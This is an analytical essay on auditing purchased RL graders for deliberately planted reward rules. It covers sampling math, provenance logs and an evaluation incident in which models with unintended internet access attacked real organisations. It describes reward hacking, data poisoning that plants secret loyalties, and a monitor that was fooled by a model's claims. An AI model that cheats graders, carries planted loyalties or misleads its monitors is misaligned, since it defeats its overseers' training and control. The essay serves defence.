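Strange code also doesn't prove that a person intended it. Language models write odd special cases without being asked, like the patches in Rajan's audit that recognised particular tests. If a supplier asks a model to stop a grader from failing on Halden tasks, the model might add the vendor exception because it stops the failures. An employee who wanted the exception could also ask a model to write it and later blame the model, so the supplier should keep the prompt along with the code.

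If the buyer has the prompt, it can give the same model the same prompt and files many times, replacing Halden with the invented firm Norvik in half the runs. If the model writes exceptions for both firms equally often, the original exception was probably due to a general flaw in how the model writes code. If it writes them only for Halden, either the model is biased towards Halden or something else in the files favours Halden. If it never writes one, someone may have edited the code after the model wrote it.

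### How much should one sign change the buyer's mind?

In a hypothetical package of 10,000 tasks, 10 are plants and 2,240 have honest defects. The rate of honest defects is the 22.4% that Rajan measured with the weaker of two attacking models, and the other numbers are assumptions. If an audit flags all of these 2,250 tasks and nothing else, only 0.4% of the flagged tasks are plants.

Now suppose that a particular sign, such as a reward that depends on a vendor's name, appears in 90% of plants and 0.1% of honest defects. The buyer can expect it in 9 plants and 2.24 honest defects, so the chance that a flagged task with the sign is a plant is

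$$\frac{10 \times 0.9}{10 \times 0.9 + 2240 \times 0.001} = \frac{9}{11.24} \approx 80\%$$

If the sign is ten times commoner in honest defects, the chance falls to 29%.

| Honest defects with the sign | Expected number | Chance that a task with the sign is a plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 98% |
| 0.1% | 2.2 | 80% |
| 1% | 22.4 | 29% |
| 10% | 224 | 4% |

The answer depends much less on the 90%. If only 45% of plants had the sign, the 80% would fall to 67%. The buyer most needs to know how often honest graders contain the sign, but there seems to be no published figure. The buyer could count the sign in defects from graders it built itself, but it would need many defects. Even if none of 3,000 had the sign, the buyer could only conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate was below about 0.1%.

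The example also assumes that the package contains plants. Suppose instead that it has a 1% chance of containing ten and a 99% chance of containing none. A task with the sign then has only about a 4% chance of being a plant. But the number of such tasks is also evidence, because the buyer would expect about 11 if there are ten plants and about 2 if there are none. Finding 11 is roughly 12,000 times more likely with plants than without, which raises the probability that the package contains plants from 1% to about 99%. This assumes that the honest defects arose separately. If they could be copies of one mistake, finding 11 such tasks is much weaker evidence.

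A 29% chance is far too low to accuse the supplier, but high enough for the buyer to stop using its graders for a while and ask who wrote the code.

### The Irregular case

A supplier's fault that affected four AI developers in 2026 shows what such an inquiry needs, although it concerned evaluations rather than training and involved no reward rule. Irregular builds cybersecurity tests in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers. The developers' models were told that they had no internet access, but they did, and some of them broke into real organisations. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google disclosed incidents separately over seven weeks. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular then confirmed that all four companies' breaches were part of the same issue.

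Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the company's own account from August, attributes attacks by a few models on a real company to human error. Irregular's engineers chose a company name they believed was fictional, and their background check missed a real domain with the same name. Internet access was also open by mistake, so the models attacked the real company. Irregular said such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

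The developers could establish much of this because they had kept transcripts. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 stored runs. The review began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI about a similar incident (OpenAI, 2026). Meta's security team reviewed more than 10,000 records of its model's activity.

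A transcript includes both the instruction that there was no internet and the replies from real systems, which is enough to establish that the environment was wrong, but not how that happened. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. OpenAI's statement relies heavily on Irregular's investigation, which was still under way. In November Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said that the isolation controls had not been set up for the tests and cited time pressure, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

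Someone who wanted AI models to attack a particular company could have given its name to the fictional target and left the connection open, and the transcripts would look the same as after an honest mistake. Nothing suggests that anyone did this. The models came across some of the victim organisations by themselves, nobody obviously gained, and the affair damaged Irregular's reputation, so an error is by far the likelier explanation. To confirm it, an investigator would want to know who chose the name, what the background check found, when the real domain first existed and who last changed the network settings. Irregular's account gives none of these details. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, complained that "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader."

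The accounts also differ on what the companies had in common. Irregular traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario. Anthropic says each of its three incidents involved a different fictional scenario, and in one of them the model published a malicious software package without any clash of company names. The simplest reading is that one fault, the open connection, affected several scenarios. Repairing only the scenario with the clashing name would have left the others dangerous. Similarly, a buyer who finds the fault in a grader still needs a list of everything that fault affected.

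In its September follow-up, Anthropic reported that its original search for incidents, which used AI agents, had missed a set of transcripts of runs with internet access. Staff came across them in August while collecting files for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including ones from reinforcement learning environments. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan picked out and found nothing else as serious. With an index of which supplier's environment each run had used, Anthropic might have found the missing transcripts at the start.

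Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation. It had said that the models attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation, but its main evidence was the models' own written reasoning. It later reran one model, Mythos 5, from chosen points in the transcript after editing the evidence the model saw. Stronger evidence that the internet was real did little to change the model's behavior until that evidence became unambiguous. When Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, it found that they would have missed this incident because they accepted Mythos 5's claims that the environment was simulated and no real harm was taking place. Investigators should be equally wary when a coding model or a supplier explains a strange branch in a grader.

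### Records to arrange before anything goes wrong

If the buyer waits to collect evidence until it suspects a supplier, the evidence may be gone. A commentary in SC Media on evaluation contracts describes how evidence gets lost: logs expire, the people running the tests are never told the build numbers, and nobody records which jobs used a changed setting. It recommends keeping a dated record of every run, with the version of the environment and its actual network settings.

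For training, the equivalent is a log entry for each reward that records the task, the rollout, the model checkpoint and a hash of the whole grader package. The hash has to cover the settings files, because the disguised Halden grader keeps the vendor's name in one. At 300 bytes per entry, the 80,000 rewards from one pass through the Halden package would take 24 megabytes. If the buyer later finds the exception in version 1.3, it can list every reward from that version and every checkpoint trained on those rewards. For a hosted grader, the buyer can log only the version number the server reports, which may be false.

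The log is useful only if the buyer also has the versions it refers to. The buyer should keep an unchangeable copy of each delivery, and the supplier should digitally sign each delivery. The signature ties that exact package to the supplier's key, so the supplier can't later claim to have delivered something else. It doesn't show that the package is free of planted rules, and an intruder who steals the key can sign packages too.

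To find out who wrote a rule, the buyer needs a change history that records each edit, its author, who approved it and why it was made. Git, which most developers use for this, accepts any author name, so the supplier should require signed edits. A supplier can also rewrite the history, but the buyer can check for this by keeping a copy from every delivery and comparing the earlier entries. Freelancers who write rubrics can appear under a code number, as long as the supplier can match the number to a person. For code written by a model, the history should include the model, the prompt and the employee who accepted the result.

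All this requires access to the source code. A supplier that won't share it could deposit each version with a third party, which would release the code if the buyer found suspicious rewards.

The contract also needs to cover past deliveries. SC Media proposes that an evaluator must notify every customer whose runs used a faulty configuration, even if the fault was found in another customer's test. Customers should also be able to have their past runs checked for the same fault. A buyer of graders could ask for these rights, and for the right to inspect old versions and question the people who wrote them for as long as the buyer uses any model trained on those versions. Notification is especially important for environments sold to several developers, because one customer may find a rule that the others have missed.

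The US agencies also recommend preserving model weights and training environments as far as an investigation needs them, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. With saved weights, an investigator can test old checkpoints for the implant and work out when the model acquired it.

### Tracking all the training data

Even perfect supplier records don't help if someone adds unrecorded data to a training run. In Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), Davidson argues that AI companies should keep tamper-proof records of all the data that goes into a model. He mainly worries that a very capable model with a secret loyalty could pass it on to its successors and eventually help someone seize power. The attacker might be a foreign state, an employee, a misaligned AI system or a combination of these.

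Davidson compares three levels of defence. Under Plan C, companies only audit their finished models. Plan B adds reliable protection against someone swapping a deployed model for another. Plan A adds the tracking. In January 2026 he suspected that frontier companies were at Plan C. He expects Plan B to be insufficient in the end, because an attacker could still slip in poisoned data that no auditor sees. With tracking, a company can filter the data before training and use the saved copy to guide its audits. In the Halden case, for example, the developer can test the names in the supplier's tasks only if it has kept the tasks.

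Davidson doesn't prescribe a mechanism. A common way to make a log tamper-evident is to chain its entries together. If *d_n* is the *n*th entry and *H* is a hash function, the log stores

$$h_n = H(h_{n-1} \,\|\, d_n)$$

where the two bars mean joining one piece of data to the other. Changing an old entry changes every hash after it. If the company regularly gives the latest hash to an outside party, an employee who alters the log can't hide the change by recalculating the rest. The chain can't reveal data that never entered the log, however, so the training program must refuse anything without an entry.

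The reason to start early is that this tracking takes time to build. Davidson thinks companies will more likely than not have it by the time these attacks could be catastrophic, partly because capable AI could speed up the engineering. But he would put slightly more research effort into Plan B (about 55%) than Plan A (40%), in case superhuman AI arrives before the tracking is ready. His piece is a rough research note. He guesses that audits from the outside could probably catch a secret loyalty in today's models, which already looks optimistic given how badly such audits did on Lamerton and Roger's narrow secret loyalty.

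This system would not catch a purchased grader with a planted rule, because the developer bought and approved the grader, and the log would list the Halden package as legitimate data. Tracking would help only after somebody had found the rule, by identifying every model that trained on it. For that, the log has to include the rollouts and rewards as well as the supplier's files, since the model learned the habit from its own rewarded attempts.

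## What share of a training mix can be audited?

Complete training records show how far a planted rule has spread, but only after someone has found the rule. Finding it requires checking tasks and graders, and no developer can check all of them thoroughly. An audit's breadth is the share of items the buyer checks, and its depth is the chance that checking a bad item reveals the plant.

A check can be run on every task and still test very little. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired a widely used set of coding tasks and confirmed that the reference solution passes and an empty answer fails in all 642 tasks of the new release. The Halden grader would pass both tests on all 10,000 of its tasks, because the reference solutions are correct and an empty answer doesn't import Halden's library.

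### How many tasks are enough?

Suppose a mix contains *K* planted items, the buyer checks a random share *s* of the mix, and a check finds the plant in a bad item with probability *d*. Each planted item is in the sample with probability *s*, so the audit catches it with probability *ds* and misses it with probability 1 − *ds*. The chance of catching at least one is about

$$1 - (1 - d s)^K$$

For a 95% chance, the share has to be roughly 3/(*dK*), as long as that is small.

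| Planted items | Chance that a check finds the plant | Share to check for a 95% chance | Out of 10,000 | Out of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 1.5% | 150 | 15,000 |
| 200 | 50% | 3% | 300 | 30,000 |
| 200 | 10% | 15% | 1,500 | 150,000 |
| 20 | 100% | 14% | 1,400 | 140,000 |
| 20 | 50% | 28% | 2,800 | 280,000 |
| 1 | 100% | 95% | 9,500 | 950,000 |
| 1 | 50% | Not possible in one pass | – | – |

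Experiments by Guo and colleagues suggest that 200 bad tasks are enough to teach a habit, however many good ones surround them. If so, the share of tasks a developer has to check for a given chance of finding a bad one stays the same as the mix grows, and a developer that buys 100 times as many tasks has to check 100 times as many.

Nobody knows the smallest number of bad items that works. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company trained a large model on 80 real environments that models had cheated in or could have cheated in. The model became willing to attack simulated outside systems to get a high score. The flaws in these environments were accidental, one environment can hold many tasks, and the experiment doesn't show that 80 environments would have the same effect in a full training mix. If 80 did have that effect, a buyer would have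 to check 3.7% of the environments instead of 1.5%.

Trad and colleagues tested model judges that caught an estimated 46% to 72% of planted security holes, so 50% is a reasonable guess for the depth of a single review. If only one item is bad, one review at that depth finds it at most half the time, even if the buyer checks every item. Five independent reviews of every item would find it about 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97).

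The calculation assumes that separate reviews are independent and that the misses within each review are too. Suppose all 200 plants carry the same excuse in the comments, and the reviewer has an even chance of seeing through it. Checking 3% of the tasks then exposes the rule about 50% of the time instead of 95%, and checking more tasks hardly helps. A different kind of check, such as running the answers instead of reading the code, would help more.

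### What counts as one item?

The number of planted items depends on how the buyer looks for them. If the buyer runs prepared answers through the disguised Halden grader, the rule is visible in 200 of the 10,000 tasks. If the buyer reads the scoring code, the rule is in a single file that all 10,000 tasks share, so the buyer can find it starting from any task.

Reading that file takes much less time than sampling tasks. Five engineers could each spend a working day on the shared function and its settings file, for a total of 40 hours, while a thorough review of 150 sampled tasks takes 300 hours at two hours per task. Because the file is short, each engineer has only one chance to notice the rule, so five should read it.

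A script can list every distinct grader file in a delivery by hashing them all. If it first replaces names and numbers with placeholders, 200 test files written from one template count as one. In the repaired benchmark, Dan and colleagues found that the program reading JavaScript test results was dropping failures on 47 tasks, and they fixed all 47 with one correction. Other defects were in files that belonged to a single task, and somebody had to open those files one at a time.

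Published training sets vary greatly in how many tasks share an environment. *EnvSched* (2026) gives the sizes of several of them.

| Training set | Tasks | Environments | Tasks per environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnvScaler | about 7,000 | 191 | 37 |
| EnvFactory | 953 | 85 | 11 |
| Agent World Model | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| MintAct | about 16,300 | 3,348 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, general tasks | 4,417 | 1,827 | 2 |

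A training mix can have far fewer graders than environments. According to *MintAct* (2026), a report on an agent that operates phones and computers, coding agents made all 3,348 environments from four base systems, and one language model judged every task. A buyer of such a set would have only one grader to examine, but couldn't find a planted preference by reading its parameters. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), an AI agent wrote Python checking functions along with the general tasks. A buyer could read those functions, but would have thousands of them to check.

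Buyers can also make the sampling unit too large. Setting up a code repository takes time, so a buyer might pick whole repositories at random and check every task in them. If all 200 planted tasks are in 5 of 400 repositories, a random sample of 1.5% of the repositories has only about a 7% chance of including at least one of those five. Drawing the same number of tasks individually would have a 95% chance of including a planted task.

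The audited share can also be measured in rollouts. If the Halden grader wrongly rewards 600 of the 80,000 rollouts in one pass through the package, a random sample of 400, or 0.5%, has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The buyer would still have to recognise it as something worse than an ordinary grading mistake.

### What would the checks cost?

Model reports indicate how large a training mix can be. *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists 85,267 tasks for training agents, including 24,667 coding tasks. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from Xiaomi, mentions more than 100,000 code tasks. *SWE-Universe* (2026) describes work on Alibaba's Qwen models that aims to produce millions of verifiable coding environments. DeepSeek assembled its own tasks, so these figures show the scale of a mix but not how much of it was bought.

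Three published efforts show how much money or time auditing takes per item. Rajan spent $14.36 on language model calls, about 29 cents a task, to attack 49 SWE-bench tasks three times each and run the passing patches beside the reference solutions. Probing 873 rewarded answers from SWE-smith cost $45.88, about 5 cents each. In the benchmark repair, 23 engineers spent 404 hours, or about two hours per flagged task, checking whether the problems that automated audits had reported in 200 of the 731 original tasks were real. Dividing the hours by the 480 tasks that the project repaired or retired gives about 50 minutes per task, but the hours may not include the final review that led to many of those changes.

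| Check | Cost per item | 10,000 tasks | 100,000 tasks | 1 million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack every task and run passing patches beside the reference | $0.29 | $2,900 | $29,000 | $293,000 |
| Run one rewarded answer per task beside the reference | $0.05 | $530 | $5,300 | $53,000 |
| Engineers review the 27% of tasks that an automated audit flags | 2 hours | 5,500 hours | 55,000 hours | 553,000 hours |
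| Engineers review a random 1.5% | 2 hours | 300 hours | 3,000 hours | 30,000 hours |

The dollar figures leave out computing time and setup work. They also apply only to coding tasks with a reference solution, and more than half of the tasks in *DeepSeek-V3.2* are web searches. Even so, a developer that pays for a frontier training run can easily afford to run a model over every coding task it buys. Engineers are the scarce resource, since reviewing the flagged tasks in a set of one million would take about 300 engineers a year.

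All three efforts were looking for bugs, and some of the money would pay for work that finds only bugs. Rajan's attacking model wasn't shown any scoring code, so on a Halden task it would earn the planted reward only if it happened to import Halden's library. Even then, the task would just be listed with many others that have weak tests.

The 5-cent probe is better value for finding a plant because it examines answers that the grader has rewarded. If the model has begun to collect planted rewards, some of those answers will be wrong and will use the same library. The probe misses a rule that favours Halden among correct answers, since these behave like the reference solution. It also creates a lot of other work, because at the rate Rajan found in SWE-smith, about 19,000 of 100,000 answers would differ from the reference on a case the task describes, and someone would have to judge which differences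 matter.

In one of the two audits behind the 404 hours, a language model read the failed runs of four agent set-ups and judged whether the agent's model or the task was at fault. This audit could not have found the plain Halden rule, because the rule turns failures into passes and the audit covered only failed runs. The other audit compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference solution, without running anything. The engineers rejected the reports on 45 of the 200 flagged tasks. At two hours per task, they spent about 90 hours on false alarms.

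The repair also gives a rough estimate of depth for accidental errors. Dan and colleagues repaired or discarded 34 tasks mainly because their tests were insufficient. Rajan then attacked 100 tasks from the repaired set and found wrong patches that passed the tests on 23. If that rate holds for all 642 repaired tasks, about 148 weak tasks remained, so the project had dealt with only 34 of about 182, or 19%. This estimate could be far off, because the two teams defined weakness differently and Rajan's attacker was looking specifically for this fault. At a depth of 19%, a buyer would have to check 8% of a mix for a 95% chance of finding at least one of 200 bad tasks.

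Developers can save money by auditing tasks after filtering them, which usually means dropping those the model always or never solves. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a language model, reports that two filters left about 2,000 of 10,000 tasks. Tasks with planted rules may be especially likely to pass such a filter. *DeepSeek-V3.2* kept only general tasks that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts. If a Halden task is too hard for the model but 5% of its attempts import the library, the planted rule will almost certainly reward at least one of the 100 attempts, and the task stays in. If 100 of the 200 Halden tasks remained among the 2,000, the buyer would have to check about 60 tasks instead of 150.

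### Should the buyer start with tasks the model rarely passes?

A developer could also use the training run to decide which tasks to audit. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* with two graders. One needed few resources and scored every attempt. The other was stricter but needed more resources, so it could check only some of the attempts that passed. In each training batch, the researchers first checked the tasks with the fewest passing attempts.

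The reason for this order is the way GRPO calculates advantages. If *k* of *n* attempts pass and the rest fail, each passing attempt has an advantage of

$$A_k = \sqrt{\frac{(n-1)(n-k)}{n\,k}}$$

Li and colleagues use a slightly different standard deviation from the one in the earlier examples. A cheating attempt is reinforced far more strongly when it is the only attempt that passes than when many others pass too, so catching it in that case does more good.

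| Passes among 16 attempts | Advantage of each | Total for all passing attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 1.68 | 6.71 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 7.75 |
| 12 | 0.56 | 6.71 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 |

In the main experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote solutions to programming problems. It could cheat by defining its own test function, which the basic grader would run. The model cheated on 24% of attempts at the start of training, which ran for 40 steps. The strict grader checked about a third of the passing attempts. When it caught a cheat, the reward was as far below the reward for an ordinary failure as the reward for a pass was above it.

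When Li and colleagues checked the tasks with the fewest passes first, cheating fell to nearly zero within about ten steps in all three runs. When they checked tasks in random order with the same budget rule and penalty, 36% to 52% of attempts still involved cheating at the end, not much better than the 53% without any audit. The ordered audit also used 53% as many checks as the random one, because its budget shrank as cheating disappeared. A single run on arithmetic puzzles gave a similar result, with 0.08% cheating under the ordered audit and 50% under the random one.

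The penalty for a caught cheat mattered as much as the order of checking. When a caught cheat received only the reward for an ordinary failure, checking the tasks with the fewest passes worked no better than checking random ones. Checking 10% of the passing attempts left cheating at 40% and 45% in two runs, while checking 20% was enough to remove it.

This order works well for finding a planted rule at first, but gets worse as the model learns the rule. Suppose none of the 16 attempts at a hard Halden task passes the tests, but one imports Halden's library. The planted rule rewards that attempt, so the task has one pass and the audit checks it immediately. Once the model imports the library in 12 of 16 attempts, the task has 12 passes and moves towards the back of the queue.

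The strict grader's budget may run out before it reaches the Halden task. In a batch of 16 tasks where one task has one pass, another has two, and so on up to 16, there are 136 passes. A budget of a third of them, about 45, is used up by the tasks with one to nine passes, so the strict grader never checks the Halden task, which has 12. Each of that task's wrong answers gets only a small push, but together they get nearly twice the push of a single rewarded answer, so training keeps reinforcing the habit.

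Tasks with a planted rule that rewards something the model already does often would start near the back of the audit order. Genuine successes also move a task back. If 8 of the 16 attempts solve a Halden task and the planted rule rewards 4 failures as well, the task has 12 passes instead of 8, and the audit doesn't reach it. The supplier's grader helps determine the number of passes, so a supplier that knows the buyer's method can move its own tasks to where the audit won't reach them. Li and colleagues mention earlier work by Sakib and colleagues that favours tasks with more passes to get more precise estimates. A buyer looking for planted rules should audit some tasks with few passes and some with many.

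A buyer also has an easier job than Li and colleagues, who wanted to stop the cheating during training and so had to counter most of what encouraged it. A buyer that finds a planted rule can delete it and rescore everything, so one clear example may be enough. In the first five steps of the main experiment, more than half of the ordered checks caught a cheat. Even the 10% budget, which couldn't stop the cheating, would have exposed it quickly.

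The weakness in that experiment was accidental, and the model was exploiting it in a quarter of all attempts. No one has tried the method on a rule that affects 2% of tasks. The method also depends on a strict grader that is always right, and the experiment used models with only 3 or 4 billion parameters.

### Choosing a sample the supplier can't predict

Suppose a developer can run 1,500 perfect checks on a mix of 100,000 tasks. Nine large suppliers provided 11,000 tasks each, and a small one provided 1,000. The developer considers tasks that mention a commercial product risky, and 10,000 of the large suppliers' tasks do. It could sample the whole mix at random, sample only the risky tasks, or check 150 tasks from each supplier. The table gives the chance of catching at least one planted task in three situations.

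| Sampling plan | 20 planted among the risky tasks | 200 planted among the large suppliers' other tasks | 20 planted by the small supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 26% | 95% | 26% |
| Risky tasks only | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| 150 from each supplier | 24% | 94% | 96% |
| 500 checks on each plan | 70% | 85% | 68% |

Checking only risky tasks works very well if the developer has guessed the right risk and is useless otherwise. Checking the same number of tasks from each supplier protects against a small supplier with a few highly effective planted tasks, with little loss elsewhere in this example. However, the number of checks grows with the number of suppliers. ChinaTalk mentions dozens, and 150 checks on each of 40 suppliers would total 6,000. If a small supplier also needed 200 planted tasks to teach a habit, those would make up a fifth of its delivery, and random sampling would catch at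 least one 95% of the time.

I would be hard for a developer to know in advance which situation it is in, so splitting the budget seems sensible.

These percentages assume that the supplier doesn't know which tasks the developer will check. A supplier that knows can put its plants in other tasks, and the chance of catching one falls to zero however large the sample is. Random sampling prevents this because every set of 200 tasks is equally likely to escape the check, so it is worth spending part of the budget on randomly chosen tasks even when the developer has good ideas about which ones are risky.

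Research audits don't need this protection and often lack it. Rajan took the first 50 tasks in the dataset, all from two of its 12 repositories, and dropped one that didn't run properly. This selection is harmless when defects are accidental, but a supplier that expected it could keep planted logic out of the first 50 tasks.

The developer should therefore take a fixed copy of each delivery before drawing the sample, and draw a new sample each time. Asking the supplier about a particular task reveals that somebody has read it, so the developer can save its questions until the audit is over or mix in questions about tasks it hasn't checked. If the supplier hosts the grader, checks have to look like ordinary training traffic, or the supplier can see which tasks are in the sample as they arrive.

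A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *anthropic has some alignment problems* makes a similar argument about models that cheat. The commenter thinks a developer doesn't have to remove every opportunity to cheat if it usually catches cheating and the model can't work out where cheating would go unpunished. The argument applies better to a supplier as a company than to an employee or an intruder, who have less to lose. With a 26% chance of discovery, planting reward logic has a negative expected payoff once the loss from being caught is about three times the gain.

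### What do laboratories disclose about their reviews?

Anthropic's post of 31 August 2026 gives the most detailed account. The company began with a few classifiers and later had software check every environment before and during a training run. By spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than this system could vet them, and people couldn't keep up with the flagged cases. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in the production mix for problems including cheating, broken tasks and wrong settings, and each had to pass a new certification before returning.

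This audit covers the whole training mix, but its depth is unknown. Anthropic says that some flawed environments got past its detection, and that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms. Such dismissals reduce the audit's depth. If a monitor flags 80% of bad environments and reviewers uphold 60% of those flags, only 48% of the bad environments get fixed.

The post doesn't say how many of the environments came from suppliers, whether those go through a different review, or whether anyone looks for deliberately planted rules. Anthropic's documentation for its Claude 4 models, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, lists non-public third-party data and data from labelling services and paid contractors among the training material. The LessWrong post also repeats a pseudonymous writer's claim, based on anonymous sources, that Anthropic had recently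 paused purchases from data suppliers. Anthropic's post doesn't mention a pause.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a thorough process for checking environments that DeepSeek builds itself. Several AI agents attempt each new coding task, and another agent inspects the environment and the attempts for factual errors, mismatches between the task and its grading, and ways to cheat. If it finds a problem, a repair agent fixes the task and the inspection starts again. DeepSeek also reviews tasks again whenever it uses them in a new training run, because the new attempts may reveal faults that the old ones didn't. Reviews based on new attempts are more independent than repeated readings of the same file, so they should add more depth. DeepSeek's report gives no error rates.

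Researchers outside the largest companies have also screened full sets of environments. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes using GPT-5.4 to judge each of 14,399 terminal environments against a set of quality criteria. Because the criteria cover general quality, this screening could miss a competently planted rule in an otherwise well-made task.

None of these accounts gives the share of purchased environments that a laboratory reviews, or how often its review would find a planted rule. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend reviewing training data but give no figures either. A laboratory could measure its detection rate by planting rules itself, as in the Norvik test, and could publish the result without naming a supplier or revealing what it trains on.
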